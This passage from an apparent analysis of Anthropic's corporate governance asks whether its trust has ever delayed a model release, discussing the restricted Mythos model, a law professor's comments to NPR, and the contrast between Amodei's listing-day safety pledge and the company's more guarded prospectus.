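Neither the trust nor its directors are publicly known to have delayed a model against management's wishes. The closest candidate is Mythos, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April 2026 because it was so good at finding ways to attack software. The company released a similar model, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June with extra safeguards.

Stavros Gadinis, who teaches law at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay Mythos for several months. He did not describe anything the trustees did, and outsiders would also see agreement if the trustees had simply accepted the founders' decision. He added that Anthropic felt it was "leading the pack" at the time. In the halt model, this is the easy case, where competitive pressure is low and the developer makes the right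 choice without help.

On the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would bend to neither "business nor political pressure". The prospectus is more guarded. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally, but will slow its frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus far more easily than over a speech, so the prospectus is probably the better guide to what management will do in a close race.
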